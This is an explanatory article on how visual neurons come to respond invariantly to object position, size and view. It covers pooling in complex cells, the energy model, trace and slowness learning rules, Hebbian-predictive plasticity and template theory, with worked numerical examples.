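# How neurons acquire invariances and what brain architecture contributes

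## The question and the terms it needs

Some neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, fire when an edge of one orientation appears anywhere in a fairly large patch of the visual field. They keep firing if the edge slides sideways but stop if it tilts. Neuroscientists call a response invariant to a change in the stimulus if it stays the same despite that change. Further along the visual pathway, neurons respond to whole objects at many positions and sizes, and neuroscientists disagree about how they come to do so. The brain's wiring may be enough alone, or an animal may have to learn its invariances by watching things move, approach and turn. The wiring may also determine which invariances the animal learns easily. The disagreement is sharpest over objects the animal has never seen, because it cannot have learned from those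 objects how they look when they move.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, described one such neuron. They recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, bars and edges of light onto a screen. The neuron described did not respond to small spots and responded little or not at all to bars. It fired when a vertical edge with its bright side on the left appeared anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long, roughly the width of a fist and a half at arm's length. Lighting the whole region evenly had no effect.

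A neuron's receptive field is the part of sensory space, and the pattern within it, that drives the neuron. Hubel and Wiesel defined the term by the region alone, but for a cell that responds to a vertical edge, the region means little without the edge. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) defines selectivity as the features that drive a neuron most strongly, and invariance as the variations in the image that leave its response high. An account of vision needs both terms, because a neuron that responded equally to everything would be invariant to every change but would carry no information. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) mapped sets of images that drive a visual neuron equally well, and suggested that transformations with names, such as shifts and rotations, may be a small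 fraction of those that leave its response unchanged.

Real neurons are only approximately invariant. Even the steadiest of Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded somewhat more strongly at some positions than at others, and *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* describes cells that become sensitive to the exact placement of light and dark bands at low contrast. "Tolerance" is the better word for an invariance that is partial or holds over a limited range.

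### Simple cells, complex cells and pooling

Most of the cells in the 1962 series, 233 of the 303, were what Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells. A simple cell has distinct regions lying side by side, some where light raises its firing and others where light suppresses it. Using a map of these regions, one can predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to a new shape. Moving an edge slightly off the border between two regions usually weakens the response badly. The other 70 were complex cells, like the one with the 16-degree field. Complex cells also required the right orientation, but Hubel and Wiesel could not explain their responses with any such map.

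Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from simple cells that prefer the same orientation and whose fields are staggered across part of the visual field. If these cells prefer vertical edges, a vertical edge anywhere in that area excites at least one of them, which in turn excites the complex cell. This operation is called pooling. It combines the responses of units that prefer the same feature at different positions, sizes or views, by taking their sum, maximum or sum of squares. Hubel and Wiesel called their scheme "obviously tentative". They also found it odd that complex cells are less selective than the simple cells feeding them, since selectivity increases at each stage from the retina to the simple cells.

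Pooling works only with a nonlinear step. Suppose a cell just added up the light across its field, using fixed positive and negative weights, and a thin bright bar raised its firing by the same amount at every position. A uniformly bright field is equivalent to many such bars side by side, so it would excite the cell more than any single bar. Yet diffuse light hardly affects complex cells. Carandini (2006), in *What simple and complex cells compute*, adds that complex cells respond both when a bar appears and when it disappears, which no single weighted sum can produce. Carandini reviews a model, published by Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst in 1978, in which several subunits resembling simple cells each take a weighted sum of the light and pass on only the part above a threshold. The complex cell then adds up their outputs.

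### The energy model

A version from the 1980s, the energy model, uses squaring as the nonlinear step and makes the invariance exact. Take a grating, a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark bands. Its phase φ is the position of the bands within one cycle, expressed as an angle, so that a shift of 360° brings the pattern back onto itself. Two simple cells with the same preferred orientation and spacing, but with fields a quarter of a cycle apart, respond to the grating as

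r₁ = cos φ and r₂ = sin φ.

Each response swings between 1 and −1 as the grating slides past. The complex cell squares both and adds them:

E = cos² φ + sin² φ = 1.

The two squares are 0.75 and 0.25 at 30°, 0 and 1 at 90°, and 0.25 and 0.75 at 120°. Their sum is always 1. The cell is still selective for orientation, because a grating at the wrong orientation keeps both simple cells' responses, and therefore their squares, close to zero.

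Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a more realistic circuit has four simple cells, with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each of which passes on only its positive values. If the complex cell squares these outputs before adding them, the total is again exactly 1. *Object recognition in primates* uses a simpler model in which the complex cell adds the four outputs without squaring them. For idealised responses, that total varies between 1 and about 1.41 as the grating moves, so the cell is tolerant to the movement but not strictly invariant. Biological cells come reasonably close to the energy model. *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy* (Emerson, Bergen and Adelson, 1992) reports that the responses of complex cells in cats to single bars and pairs of bars were quite similar to those predicted by the basic form of the model.

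The two simple cells also show equivariance, a population response that changes systematically with the stimulus. Plotted as r₁ against r₂, their response is a point on a circle, and shifting the grating's phase by 10° moves the point 10° around it. Squaring and adding r₁ and r₂ keeps the distance from the centre but discards the angle. The grating at all its phases forms an orbit, the set of all versions of one stimulus that a family of transformations produces, and the complex cell gives the same response to every stimulus in that orbit.

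Recordings support the direction of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, with exceptions. *Functional connectivity between simple cells and complex cells in cat striate cortex* (1998) identified pairs of neurons whose firing was correlated in the way a direct synapse would produce. All these connections ran from the simple cell to the complex cell, most often between cells of similar preferred orientation. In monkeys, *Functional interactions among neurons within single columns of macaque V1* reports that simple cells fired before complex cells more often than after them, but in many pairs the complex cell fired first or the two fired together.

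Simple and complex cells may also be less distinct than their names suggest. For each of 10,228 neurons in mouse V1, Ding and colleagues used a trained network model to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, but that the model predicted would each drive the neuron to at least 85% of its response to its best image. They used the variety among the 20 images as an index of invariance. The neurons fell along a continuum, with simulated simple cells at one end and simulated complex cells at the other. Neurons were also more invariant than the neurons that sent them input, as expected if they pool their inputs. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) fitted small models to V1 neurons of mice and monkeys. The models' tolerance to different samples of the same texture rose mainly at the last step, where they pool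 across space, and models that pooled more widely were more tolerant.

The evidence for pooling in the adult circuit is good, but it doesn't explain how the right simple cells came to converge on the right complex cell.

### From edges to objects

Hubel and Wiesel saw that the brain could repeat the step. A shape's borders excite a combination of complex cells, and many of the same cells respond after the shape moves slightly. A neuron at a higher stage that receives input from that combination would respond to the shape across a range of positions. The brain would then not need thousands of detectors for each shape, one for each position.

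In primates the pathway runs from V1 through intermediate areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main cortical stage of object vision. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes neurons as responding to simple edges in V1, shapes and textures in V4, and specific objects in IT. Tolerance to changes in an object's position and size also grows along the pathway. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* (Piasini, Soltuzu and colleagues, 2021) notes that simple cells in V1 are highly sensitive to an edge's position, while IT neurons keep their preference for an object when its position and size change. The paper's own experiment used rats, which have a comparable chain of areas. When the rats were shown short films, neural activity changed more slowly beyond V1 than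 in V1 itself. Neurons that respond to an object for as long as it stays in view would show this slower activity, but so would neurons that merely integrate their input over a longer time.

Kunihiko Fukushima built the repeated step into a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1979. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells, which tolerate small shifts in those features. Convolutional networks, for years the standard artificial networks for recognising images, follow the same plan. They also use weight sharing, which means that one set of connection strengths serves at every position in the image, so a detector learned in one corner is available everywhere. Such a layer is equivariant to shifts, meaning that its pattern of activity moves when the image moves. Pooling over positions then turns this equivariance into tolerance. Weight sharing takes no extra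 work in a computer, but a brain would have to keep very many separate synapses equal.

### What a learner has to assume

Suppose a monkey has often seen a certain cup on the left, in the middle and on the right of its visual field. A neuron that responds to the cup in all three places may simply have acquired a connection for each view. This kind of invariance is stimulus-specific, meaning it holds only for stimuli that the animal has already seen undergo the relevant change. Memory is enough to produce it if something marks the views as belonging together. Temporal continuity, the tendency of successive images to show the same object slightly changed, can do that. The trace rule is a learning rule that uses this continuity by linking images that arrive close together in time.

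Now the monkey sees an unfamiliar tool once, on the left, and a neuron responds. Two rules can give the same answer for every image the monkey has ever seen, yet differ on whether the neuron should respond when the tool appears on the right. Further study of those images cannot show which rule is right. If the neuron does respond, its invariance is generalised, which means that it holds for stimuli never experienced under the change. Whatever produced that invariance must have favoured one rule on grounds other than fit to the data. The cup required only ordinary smoothness, the assumption that nearly identical images should get nearly identical responses. Smoothness does not help with the tool, because its image on the right may not stimulate any of the receptors that its image on the left did.

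The assumption can also be wrong. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a reader who treated rotation as irrelevant would confuse the two.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its experience equally well. It can have several sources, which are easy to confuse. Architecture determines which units connect to which and which connections must have the same strength, but not the strengths themselves, which experience sets. The learning rule can also carry a bias. For instance, a rule that links successive images builds in the assumption that objects persist. A third source is the starting weights, the connection strengths before any experience, which evolution could have tuned. Researchers try to isolate the effect of architecture by studying untrained networks, which are artificial networks whose connection strengths are still random.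 The statistics of past experience can also act as a bias when the learner meets new objects. An animal that has watched many objects move without turning into something else has some reason to expect the same of the next one, provided that its brain can treat all those movements as the same kind of change.

A bias can operate without anyone having intended it. In *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells* (2021), the model neurons learned from shapes of a single size. Their preferred curvature largely held when the test shapes changed size, much as it does in macaque V4. The neurons had no size changes to learn from, so this tolerance presumably came from the way the model was built.

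Pooling can similarly extend tolerance to new objects. If complex cells tolerate shifts of edges, some of that tolerance passes to any shape made of edges, including shapes the animal has never seen. But the pooling connections might have grown under genetic control, or they might have come from earlier visual experience. Finding generalised invariance in an adult animal therefore does not establish its origin.

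### Three positions

On one view, the brain's wiring supplies the invariance. Genes and brain growth lay down the pooling connections, and visual experience at most maintains them. An animal should then show tolerance with any kind of stimulus as soon as it can see, and an untrained network with the right architecture should also show a good deal of it. The view would be seriously weakened if tolerance to movement were reliably absent in animals that had never seen an object move, or if unusual visual experience could teach a neuron to treat two different objects as one. Tolerance at the moment the eyes open would be strong evidence for the view but not quite proof, because the brain is active before then and might learn from its own activity.

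The opposite view is that a general learning mechanism, with no special provision for shifts or rotations, acquires invariances from the images it receives. An animal should then have wide tolerance for changes it has seen often and little or none for others, and this tolerance should extend to new objects only as far as they resemble familiar ones. This view would be weakened if an animal with very restricted visual experience recognised an object despite a change it had never seen any object undergo. It would also be weakened if networks trained on identical images generalised differently because their units were connected differently.

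The wiring may also supply a bias that lets an animal learn the invariance from experience. Ramabaja (2021) suggests in *The Koha Code* that the architecture of biological networks already contains the inductive biases required "to enable the learning of generalized invariances". If so, architecture and experience should interact. Changing the architecture should alter what a learner gets from the same experience, and without that experience the architecture should produce little invariance. It would count against the proposal if random weights did as well as trained ones, or if a network without special structure generalised just as well from what a young animal sees. The proposal is harder to refute than its rivals because every learner has some inductive bias, so saying that the brain has one rules out almost nothing. To be testable, it must specify which connections carry the bias, which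 changes the bias applies to, and how far beyond the animal's experience the invariance should reach.

Theory alone does not show which of these views is correct. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) explains how neurons could acquire invariances by storing transformed versions of stimuli they have seen. They would store these as connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. The paper acknowledges that the theory fits equally well if evolution encoded the basic invariances and experience only refines them, and it proposes raising mice in virtual environments as a test.

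The answer may also differ from one invariance to another. A sideways shift changes the image of any object in the same way, so a fixed circuit could in principle handle it for all objects. Turning an object around reveals surfaces that the first image did not contain, and what they look like depends on the object. A circuit laid down before birth could hardly cover that case in full, so experience might still be needed to explain tolerance to viewpoint even if wiring explains tolerance to position.

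## How a neuron could learn an invariance from experience

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme needs many simple cells with the same preferred orientation to connect to one complex cell. Suppose the connections start out random and visual experience has to sort them. The simplest candidate is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active at the same time. For a neuron with output y and inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the strength wⱼ of the synapse from input j changes by

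Δwⱼ = α y xⱼ,

where α is a small positive number, the learning rate. Left alone, this rule would strengthen active synapses without end, so modellers usually limit the combined strength of a neuron's synapses. Some then weaken as others grow.

Hebbian learning groups inputs that are active together. An edge stimulates all the points along its length at once, so Hebbian learning can combine the inputs from those points into an edge detector. Masquelier and co-workers (2007) confirmed that units resembling simple cells can emerge this way from natural video.

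The same property makes it hard to build a complex cell. A single edge is never in two places at once. While it is on the left, the simple cell for that position fires and the one for the right is silent, so the synapse from the right cell does not strengthen. If a neuron starts with a slightly stronger synapse from the left cell, that synapse grows and the limit on total strength weakens the other, until the neuron responds to the edge only on the left.

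### The trace rule

Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a small change to the Hebbian rule. The neuron's current output is replaced in the formula by a running average of its recent output, the trace. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, write a rule of this kind as

Δwⱼ(t) = α ȳ(t) xⱼ(t), with ȳ(t) = (1 − η) y(t) + η ȳ(t − 1).

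The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace ȳ fades. At η = 0 the rule is ordinary Hebbian learning.

Take four simple cells that prefer vertical edges at neighbouring positions, and a neuron that adds up their weighted outputs. Each simple cell gives 1 when the edge is at its position and 0 otherwise. The neuron starts with a synapse of strength 1 from the first cell and 0 from the others. Let α and η both be 0.5, start the trace at zero, and sweep the edge across once:

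| Position of edge | Output y | Trace ȳ | Change in the active synapse, plain Hebbian rule | Change in the active synapse, trace rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.031 |

At position 2 the neuron does not yet respond to the edge, but some of its trace from position 1 remains, so the second synapse grows. On the next sweep the neuron responds weakly at position 2, which adds to the trace. The second synapse rises to 0.313 and the first to 1.563, so the ratio of the second to the first doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

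The sweeps have to run in both directions, because if they always ran from 1 to 4, the weight in this simple version would drift towards the last position. With equal numbers of sweeps each way, a low learning rate and a weight vector of fixed length, the two outer synapses settle at about 78% of the strength of the two inner ones. The neuron is then tolerant to changes in the edge's position, though not strictly invariant.

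So that the rule links views of one object and not views of different objects, Wallis, Rolls and Földiák (1993), in *Learning invariant responses to the natural transformations of objects*, suggest a trace that fades over about half a second. The eye usually still has the same object in view within that time, and one particular object rarely follows another consistently. Wallis and colleagues point to two possible sources of the trace in the brain. Some neurons keep firing for 300 to 500 milliseconds after an image that lasted only 16 milliseconds, and NMDA receptor channels at synapses stay active for up to several hundred milliseconds. *Transformation-invariant visual representations in self-organizing spiking neural networks* uses a synaptic time constant of 150 milliseconds for the same purpose in a model with spiking neurons.

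Wallis and colleagues tested the rule in an early version of VisNet, a model of the visual pathway with four layers of neurons. They swept three shapes made of edges, such as a T, across its input 1,000 times. They scored each neuron by how much its response depended on the shape compared with the shape's position. Neurons scored much higher in networks trained with the trace than in networks trained without it or left untrained. The test was small, and the shapes changed only in position.

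A neuron can still mistakenly link views of different objects, because a quick eye movement can bring two objects into view within half a second. *Exploiting temporal continuity of views to learn visual object invariance* (Bart and Hegdé, 2013) discusses a model that Isik, Leibo and Poggio deliberately exposed to such sequences. For example, a face appeared at every position except one, where a car replaced it. Individual neurons learned to respond to the car at that position. The population as a whole still distinguished the objects until about 25% of the exposure was altered, because the errors occurred at random positions and most neurons responded correctly at any given position.

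### Slowness as a goal

While the trace rule specifies what happens at each synapse, slow feature analysis starts from the principle that a useful output should change slowly. A cup stays in view for seconds while the light reaching any one receptor changes from moment to moment, so a slowly changing output is more likely to represent the cup.

Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness*, describe the method as a search through some family of functions. Each function gᵢ turns the current input x(t) into an output yᵢ(t) = gᵢ(x(t)). With angle brackets for an average over time, the task is to minimise

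⟨(dyᵢ/dt)²⟩

subject to ⟨yᵢ⟩ = 0, ⟨yᵢ²⟩ = 1, and ⟨yᵢ yⱼ⟩ = 0 for every output yⱼ already found.

Without the constraints, the best solution would be an output that never changes and so carries no information. Shrinking the output would also lower the mean squared rate of change, since halving the output cuts it to a quarter. Fixing the variance at 1 prevents this. The mean must also be zero because the variance is computed as the mean square, and a constant output of 1 would otherwise meet that constraint. Decorrelation stops the second output from copying the first. As *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* notes, it also orders the outputs by slowness.

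Once signals are scaled to the same variance, their slowness can be compared by their mean squared rate of change. For a sine wave with unit variance and a frequency of f cycles per second, this is (2πf)². If a grating drifts past a simple cell at one cycle per second, and gratings come and go over a ten-second cycle, the mean squared rate of change is a hundred times lower for a signal of the grating's presence than for a signal of its phase.

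The functions must also be instantaneous. Otherwise, a neuron could produce a slow output by averaging its input over several seconds, without detecting anything that changes slowly in the world. The energy model of a complex cell meets this requirement because its output depends only on the simple cells' current activity. If the family of functions includes squares and products of the inputs, it includes the energy model's sum of squares. Sprekeler and colleagues report that slow feature analysis of image sequences made from natural photographs finds functions with many properties of complex cells. Modellers have also applied it to retinal waves, the activity that crosses the retina before the eyes open.

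The two approaches are closely related. Sprekeler and colleagues considered a neuron that adds up uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. For such a neuron, minimising the output's rate of change is equivalent to maximising the variance of a suitably smoothed copy of the output. Hebbian learning with a fixed total weight maximises variance, so Hebbian learning on smoothed signals finds the slowest feature. The trace is one such smoothed signal. It weights fast and slow fluctuations a little differently from slow feature analysis, but the two should learn similar connections when most of the input changes slowly. The smoothing affects only learning, so it does not delay the neuron's response to an image.

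### Overlap instead of time

Plain Hebbian learning can link two distant positions if each view between them overlaps with the next. Suppose one view of an object activates inputs 1 to 4, the next activates inputs 2 to 5, and so on. A neuron that has learned the first view has strong synapses from inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the second view excites it more than it excites competing neurons. The neuron fires, and its synapse from input 5 strengthens. By the fifth view, the same neuron responds to inputs 5 to 8, none of which were active in the first view.

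Continuous transformation learning uses the similarity between neighbouring views, regardless of when they occur, so views of other objects can come in between. In that case, the trace rule would wrongly join the different objects together.

*Spatial vs temporal continuity in view invariant visual object recognition learning* (Perry, Rolls and Stringer, 2006) compared the Hebbian rule with the trace rule in VisNet. The network was trained on five objects, each built from five or six simple solids, with 25 views of each object taken 3.6° apart as it rotated. In sequential training, all the views of one object came before the next object, and both rules did equally well when the network was tested on whether two views showed the same object. In interleaved training, the network received one view of every object before the next view of any of them. The Hebbian network still did well, but the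 trace network did worse than an untrained one because it had associated views of different objects.

However, learning from the overlap between views works only when the views are close together. When Perry and colleagues trained networks on ten views and varied the spacing between them, Hebbian learning worked at 3.6° and 7.2° but not at 18° or more, where the trace rule did better.

They also gave the objects to groups of ten students, who judged pairs of views before and after watching the training images. With steps of 3.6°, interleaved viewing improved their recognition of two views as the same object, which a rule based only on timing would not predict. With steps of 14.4°, interleaved viewing no longer helped significantly, but sequential viewing did. So people seem to use both cues. In the second experiment, the students learned better from a smooth rotation than from views in scrambled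 order, which fits the trace rule badly. The model with a trace learned best from the scrambled order, since distant views of an object then sometimes fell close together in time. Perry and colleagues suggest that an abrupt jump in the image might reset the trace.

The two cues can also correct each other. Overlap alone may merge two objects that look alike, but they rarely appear in succession, so timing can help separate them. When a cup tips and its inside comes into view, the new image may share too little with the old one for overlap to link them, but the two images still appear close together in time.

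### Combining prediction with Hebbian learning

Recent work has combined these ideas with self-supervised learning, a family of machine-learning methods that need no labels. Many of these methods train a network to give similar outputs to two versions of the same image. The easiest way to do this is to give the same output to everything, which researchers call collapse. The constraints of slow feature analysis were meant to solve the same problem. One way to prevent collapse is to push apart the outputs for unrelated images. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, doubt that the brain does this, because synapses would have to keep reversing the direction of learning depending on whether two successive images were related.

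Their own rule, latent predictive learning, changes a synapse at the rate

dwⱼ/dt = α xⱼ f′(a) [ −dy/dt + (λ/σ²)(y − m) ].

Here a is the neuron's total input, f′(a) is the slope of its response curve, m is the long-run average of its output, σ² is the output's variance, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets. The first, predictive term weakens the active synapses if the output has just risen and strengthens them if it has just fallen, so that successive images come to produce similar responses. By itself, this term drives the output to zero. The second, Hebbian term pushes the output away from its average, which keeps the neuron responding differently to different things.

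Because the Hebbian term is divided by the variance, it is larger when the output has varied little recently. Suppose the output has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 in one time step, its average is 0.5, and λ is 1. The predictive term is −0.2 and the Hebbian term is 0.1/σ². If σ² = 0.01, the sum is +9.8 and the active synapses grow. If σ² = 1, the sum is −0.1 and they shrink. This strongly pushes a neuron away from collapse when it is close to it, and keeps activity that already varies widely from growing out of control. A network of many neurons needs a third term that decorrelates them, or they all learn the same feature.

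Halvagal and Zenke first trained a single neuron on points from two clusters. Successive points usually came from the same cluster, but random noise spread them in a direction unrelated to the clusters. A purely Hebbian neuron responded to whichever direction had the larger spread, so with enough noise it failed to distinguish the clusters. A neuron using the combined rule learned to distinguish them across a large range of noise levels.

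Halvagal and Zenke then trained a deep network on pairs of altered copies of photographs, with each layer learning separately. A simple classifier given the network's output identified the object's category correctly 63.2% of the time. When the network was trained without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27.0%, below the 31.6% that the same kind of classifier achieved from the raw pixels. Removing the Hebbian term silenced every layer. Without decorrelation, the neurons stayed active, but their responses varied along only about one dimension. When the images were shuffled so that successive ones no longer came from the same photograph, the full rule did about as badly as the purely Hebbian one.

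The network was convolutional, though, so weight sharing had already made each feature detector available at every position. Halvagal and Zenke also averaged each detector's output over the whole image before applying the rule, and without that step the network did no better than the raw pixels on these photographs. The experiment is good evidence that a local rule can learn useful features from pairs of related images, but much weaker evidence that it can learn tolerance to position, since the architecture supplied a good deal of that tolerance.

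Later models avoid collapse or use prediction in other ways. In *Local Synaptic Rules Can Implement a SIGReg Gradient Without Backpropagation* (2026), one rule makes the responses to two views of an input alike, and a homeostatic rule steers each neuron's long-run activity towards a target distribution. A constant output would not fit a distribution with any spread. Each input requires one pass through the network and one update of the synapses. Zenke Lab's *Understanding cortical computation through the lens of joint-embedding predictive architectures* introduces a 2025 model that adds recurrent connections, so the network can use past input to predict its own next internal response. The aim is to represent an object's identity and also its motion, which a rule that only rewards sameness would tend to discard.

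Some recent models learn invariance without an explicit slowness or trace term. *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* describes a network in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and Hebbian learning reduces the prediction errors. The higher areas develop stable responses because their slowly changing predictions have to account for quickly changing input. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) keeps VisNet's layers but replaces the trace rule with correlations between the responses from two passes over the same input.

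### Learning from shuffled frames

How much of this learning really depends on the order of images? Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, approached the question with a statistical model of how a video arises. In the model, every frame is a sum of visual features. Each feature i has an identity variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and several attributes aᵢⱼ, which describe how it looks at that moment:

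image(t) = Σᵢ sᵢ(t) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(t) bᵢⱼ + noise.

The bᵢⱼ are small image patterns that the model learns. It expects identities to persist from frame to frame and attributes to change smoothly.

Berkes and colleagues fitted the model to video from a camera on the head of a cat exploring outdoors. The learned patterns looked like the receptive fields of simple cells. Patterns belonging to one feature had similar positions, orientations and spacings but different phases. When a grating drifted past, the attributes rose and fell with it as simple cells do, while the identity variable stayed steady, as a complex cell does. Physiologists usually classify a cell by dividing the size of its oscillation by its mean response, calling it simple if the ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. The ratio was 0.28 or less for every identity variable and 1.45 or more for every remaining attribute.

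Berkes and colleagues then shuffled the frames and fitted the model again. The patterns still resembled simple-cell receptive fields, although less closely, and all the attributes still counted as simple. This could not have happened in earlier models based on slowness, because only the stability of the complex cell's output shaped its simple cells. Their model can also learn from patterns that occur together within one frame. In the energy model, for example, a grating with a phase of 45° gives both simple cells a response of about 0.71, so a single frame contains a hint that the two belong together.

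Some tolerance to phase survived as well. The highest score for an identity variable rose to 0.63, which is less steady than before but still within the range for complex cells. The grouping suffered most. Patterns within a feature no longer matched well in spacing, most of the remaining features kept all six of their original attributes instead of the usual two to four, and the model described the video less accurately. Temporal order therefore improved the invariance, but some of it came from the model's structure, which gave each identity variable a set of attributes before any learning took place. Berkes and colleagues predicted that animals raised under strobe light would still develop simple cells, and other researchers have since tested a similar idea in rats reared on scrambled films.

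### What the rules need, and how far the invariance reaches

All of these rules depend on how the neurons are connected. In VisNet, each neuron receives input from a small region of the layer below, so receptive fields widen from layer to layer until neurons in the fourth can respond to a stimulus anywhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues point out that this keeps the number of synapses per neuron realistic, at around 10,000 in the cortex. The wiring also limits what a neuron can learn from experience, because a learning rule can adjust only existing connections. A neuron with no input from the right side of the image cannot learn to respond to an object there as it does to the same object on the left.

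The neurons also have to compete, because otherwise those with similar inputs would tend to learn the same thing. In VisNet, inhibition typically leaves about 1% of the neurons in a layer active for any one image, and mainly those neurons learn. Halvagal and Zenke's decorrelation term addresses the same problem.

The order of learning also matters. Zhang and colleagues leave the trace out of VisNet's first layer so that its neurons first learn combinations of features in a fixed arrangement, such as the vertical and horizontal bars of an L. If neurons became tolerant to each bar's position before this step, the next layer could receive the same input from an L and a T.

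An invariance learned this way is at first specific to the stimulus. In the example of the four positions, only the synapses from cells preferring vertical edges changed. The neuron's response to a horizontal edge would be unchanged, and another neuron would need its own sweeps to learn that edge. The same holds for whole objects. Rolls and Webb (2014), in *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes*, trained VisNet on two people and two vehicles, showing each in four views at 25 positions, or 100 images per object. The network then identified the four objects in natural scenes about 90% of the time and performed reasonably well at positions between the trained ones. But those images were very similar to the training images, so the result gives little evidence about whether the network could recognize a fifth object at a new position after seeing it at only one.

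New objects benefit only if they share parts the network has already learned. If its lower layers tolerate shifts of edges and corners, a higher-layer neuron that learns an unfamiliar tool in one place will also respond to it nearby. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which they first trained VisNet's early layers on features. Training only the higher layers was then enough for the network to learn a new object from views too widely spaced for overlap alone to link them. They predict that such transfer will improve as a network learns more objects. Template theory, which compares a new object with stored views of old ones, depends on a similar kind of sharing.

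The transfer is limited to the changes that the lower layers have learned to tolerate in an object's parts. If they have learned to tolerate only small shifts of a corner, a large shift of the whole tool may still activate a different set of neurons. VisNet has to learn each part separately in each region of the image because its neurons do not share weights, unlike those of a convolutional network.

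## The theory of carrying an invariance over to new objects

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed template theory, also called i-theory or M-theory, to explain how watching a few objects move could make a brain tolerant to the movement of objects it has never seen. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2014) describes a visual system that watches a few objects, called templates, and stores how each one looks in every position. When a new object appears, the system compares its image with all the stored versions of a template and pools the results. The pooled result is the same wherever the new object appears, so the system can recognize the object in any position after seeing it once.

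### Comparing a new image with stored templates

The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Write ⟨I, t⟩ for the dot product of an image I and a template t, and gI for the image after a transformation g, such as a shift of one pixel to the right. The theory rests on the identity

⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩,

where g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g. Comparing a shifted image with a template gives the same number as comparing the original image with the template shifted back. A shift only moves pixel values around, so both sides multiply the same pairs of values. A system that has stored the shifted templates can therefore work out how a new image would have compared with the template from any other position, without ever seeing it there.

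For example, suppose each image has four pixels arranged in a ring, so a value shifted off the right end reappears on the left. The system has stored all four shifts of the template (1, 2, 0, 0). The new image is (3, 1, 0, 0), and shifting it one place to the right gives (0, 3, 1, 0).

| Stored version of the template | Product with (3, 1, 0, 0) | Product with (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | 6 |
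| (0, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 |

Shifting the image moves every number down one row and the last number to the top, but the four numbers stay the same. For any image and any template, a shift only reorders the numbers. If the image shifts by h, its product with the stored version gt becomes ⟨I, h⁻¹gt⟩, and as g runs through all the shifts, so does h⁻¹g. Any pooling that ignores the order of the numbers therefore gives an invariant result. Here the maximum is 6, the sum is 12 and the sum of squares is 62 for both images.

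The stored set must include the template in every position. If the template never appeared as (2, 0, 0, 1), the maximum for the image (3, 1, 0, 0) drops to 5, while the same image in any of the other three positions still gives 6. Missing one position of the template therefore makes the system less tolerant of shifts in a new object.

Anselmi and colleagues suggest that each simple cell stores one version of a template in its synapses and that a complex cell pools the responses of simple cells that store versions of the same template. A rule like Földiák's could connect these simple cells to the complex cell, because they fire one after another as the template moves. The neuron from the earlier example, which learned to respond to a vertical edge at four positions, would be one such complex cell. If its four synapses are equally strong, an unfamiliar shape that contains a short vertical edge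 will excite it equally at all four positions. The responses of many complex cells with different templates can then represent the new shape by how well it matches each template.

That description must also distinguish one object from another. In the example, the image (2, 2, 0, 0) gives the products 6, 2, 0 and 4. Their maximum and sum are the same as for (3, 1, 0, 0), so a complex cell that computed either of these would respond identically to both images. The sum of squares separates them, since it is 56 for (2, 2, 0, 0) and 62 for (3, 1, 0, 0). A second template, (1, 0, 0, 0), also separates them, with maxima of 2 and 3. Anselmi and colleagues prove that the full distributions of products over all possible templates identify an orbit uniquely. In practice, a system needs only enough randomly chosen templates to distinguish the images it will meet. The number of templates needed grows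 with the logarithm of the number of images, so going from a thousand images to a million at most doubles it.

### Shifts, changes of size and turns in depth

The example was easy because no part of the image could leave the ring of pixels. Rotating a picture in its own plane is similar, since a full turn brings it back to where it started. For this kind of rotation, the method is exact with practically any template.

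A complex cell, however, pools over only part of the visual field. Its response to a moving object stays exactly the same only while all the nonzero products remain inside its pooling window. If the window, the object and the template extend b, b′ and a on either side of their centres, the object can move by up to b − b′ − a without changing the response. When b is 10°, b′ is 3° and a is 1°, the object can move by up to 6°. Increasing a to 3° reduces this to 4°, so smaller templates give wider tolerance to shifts.

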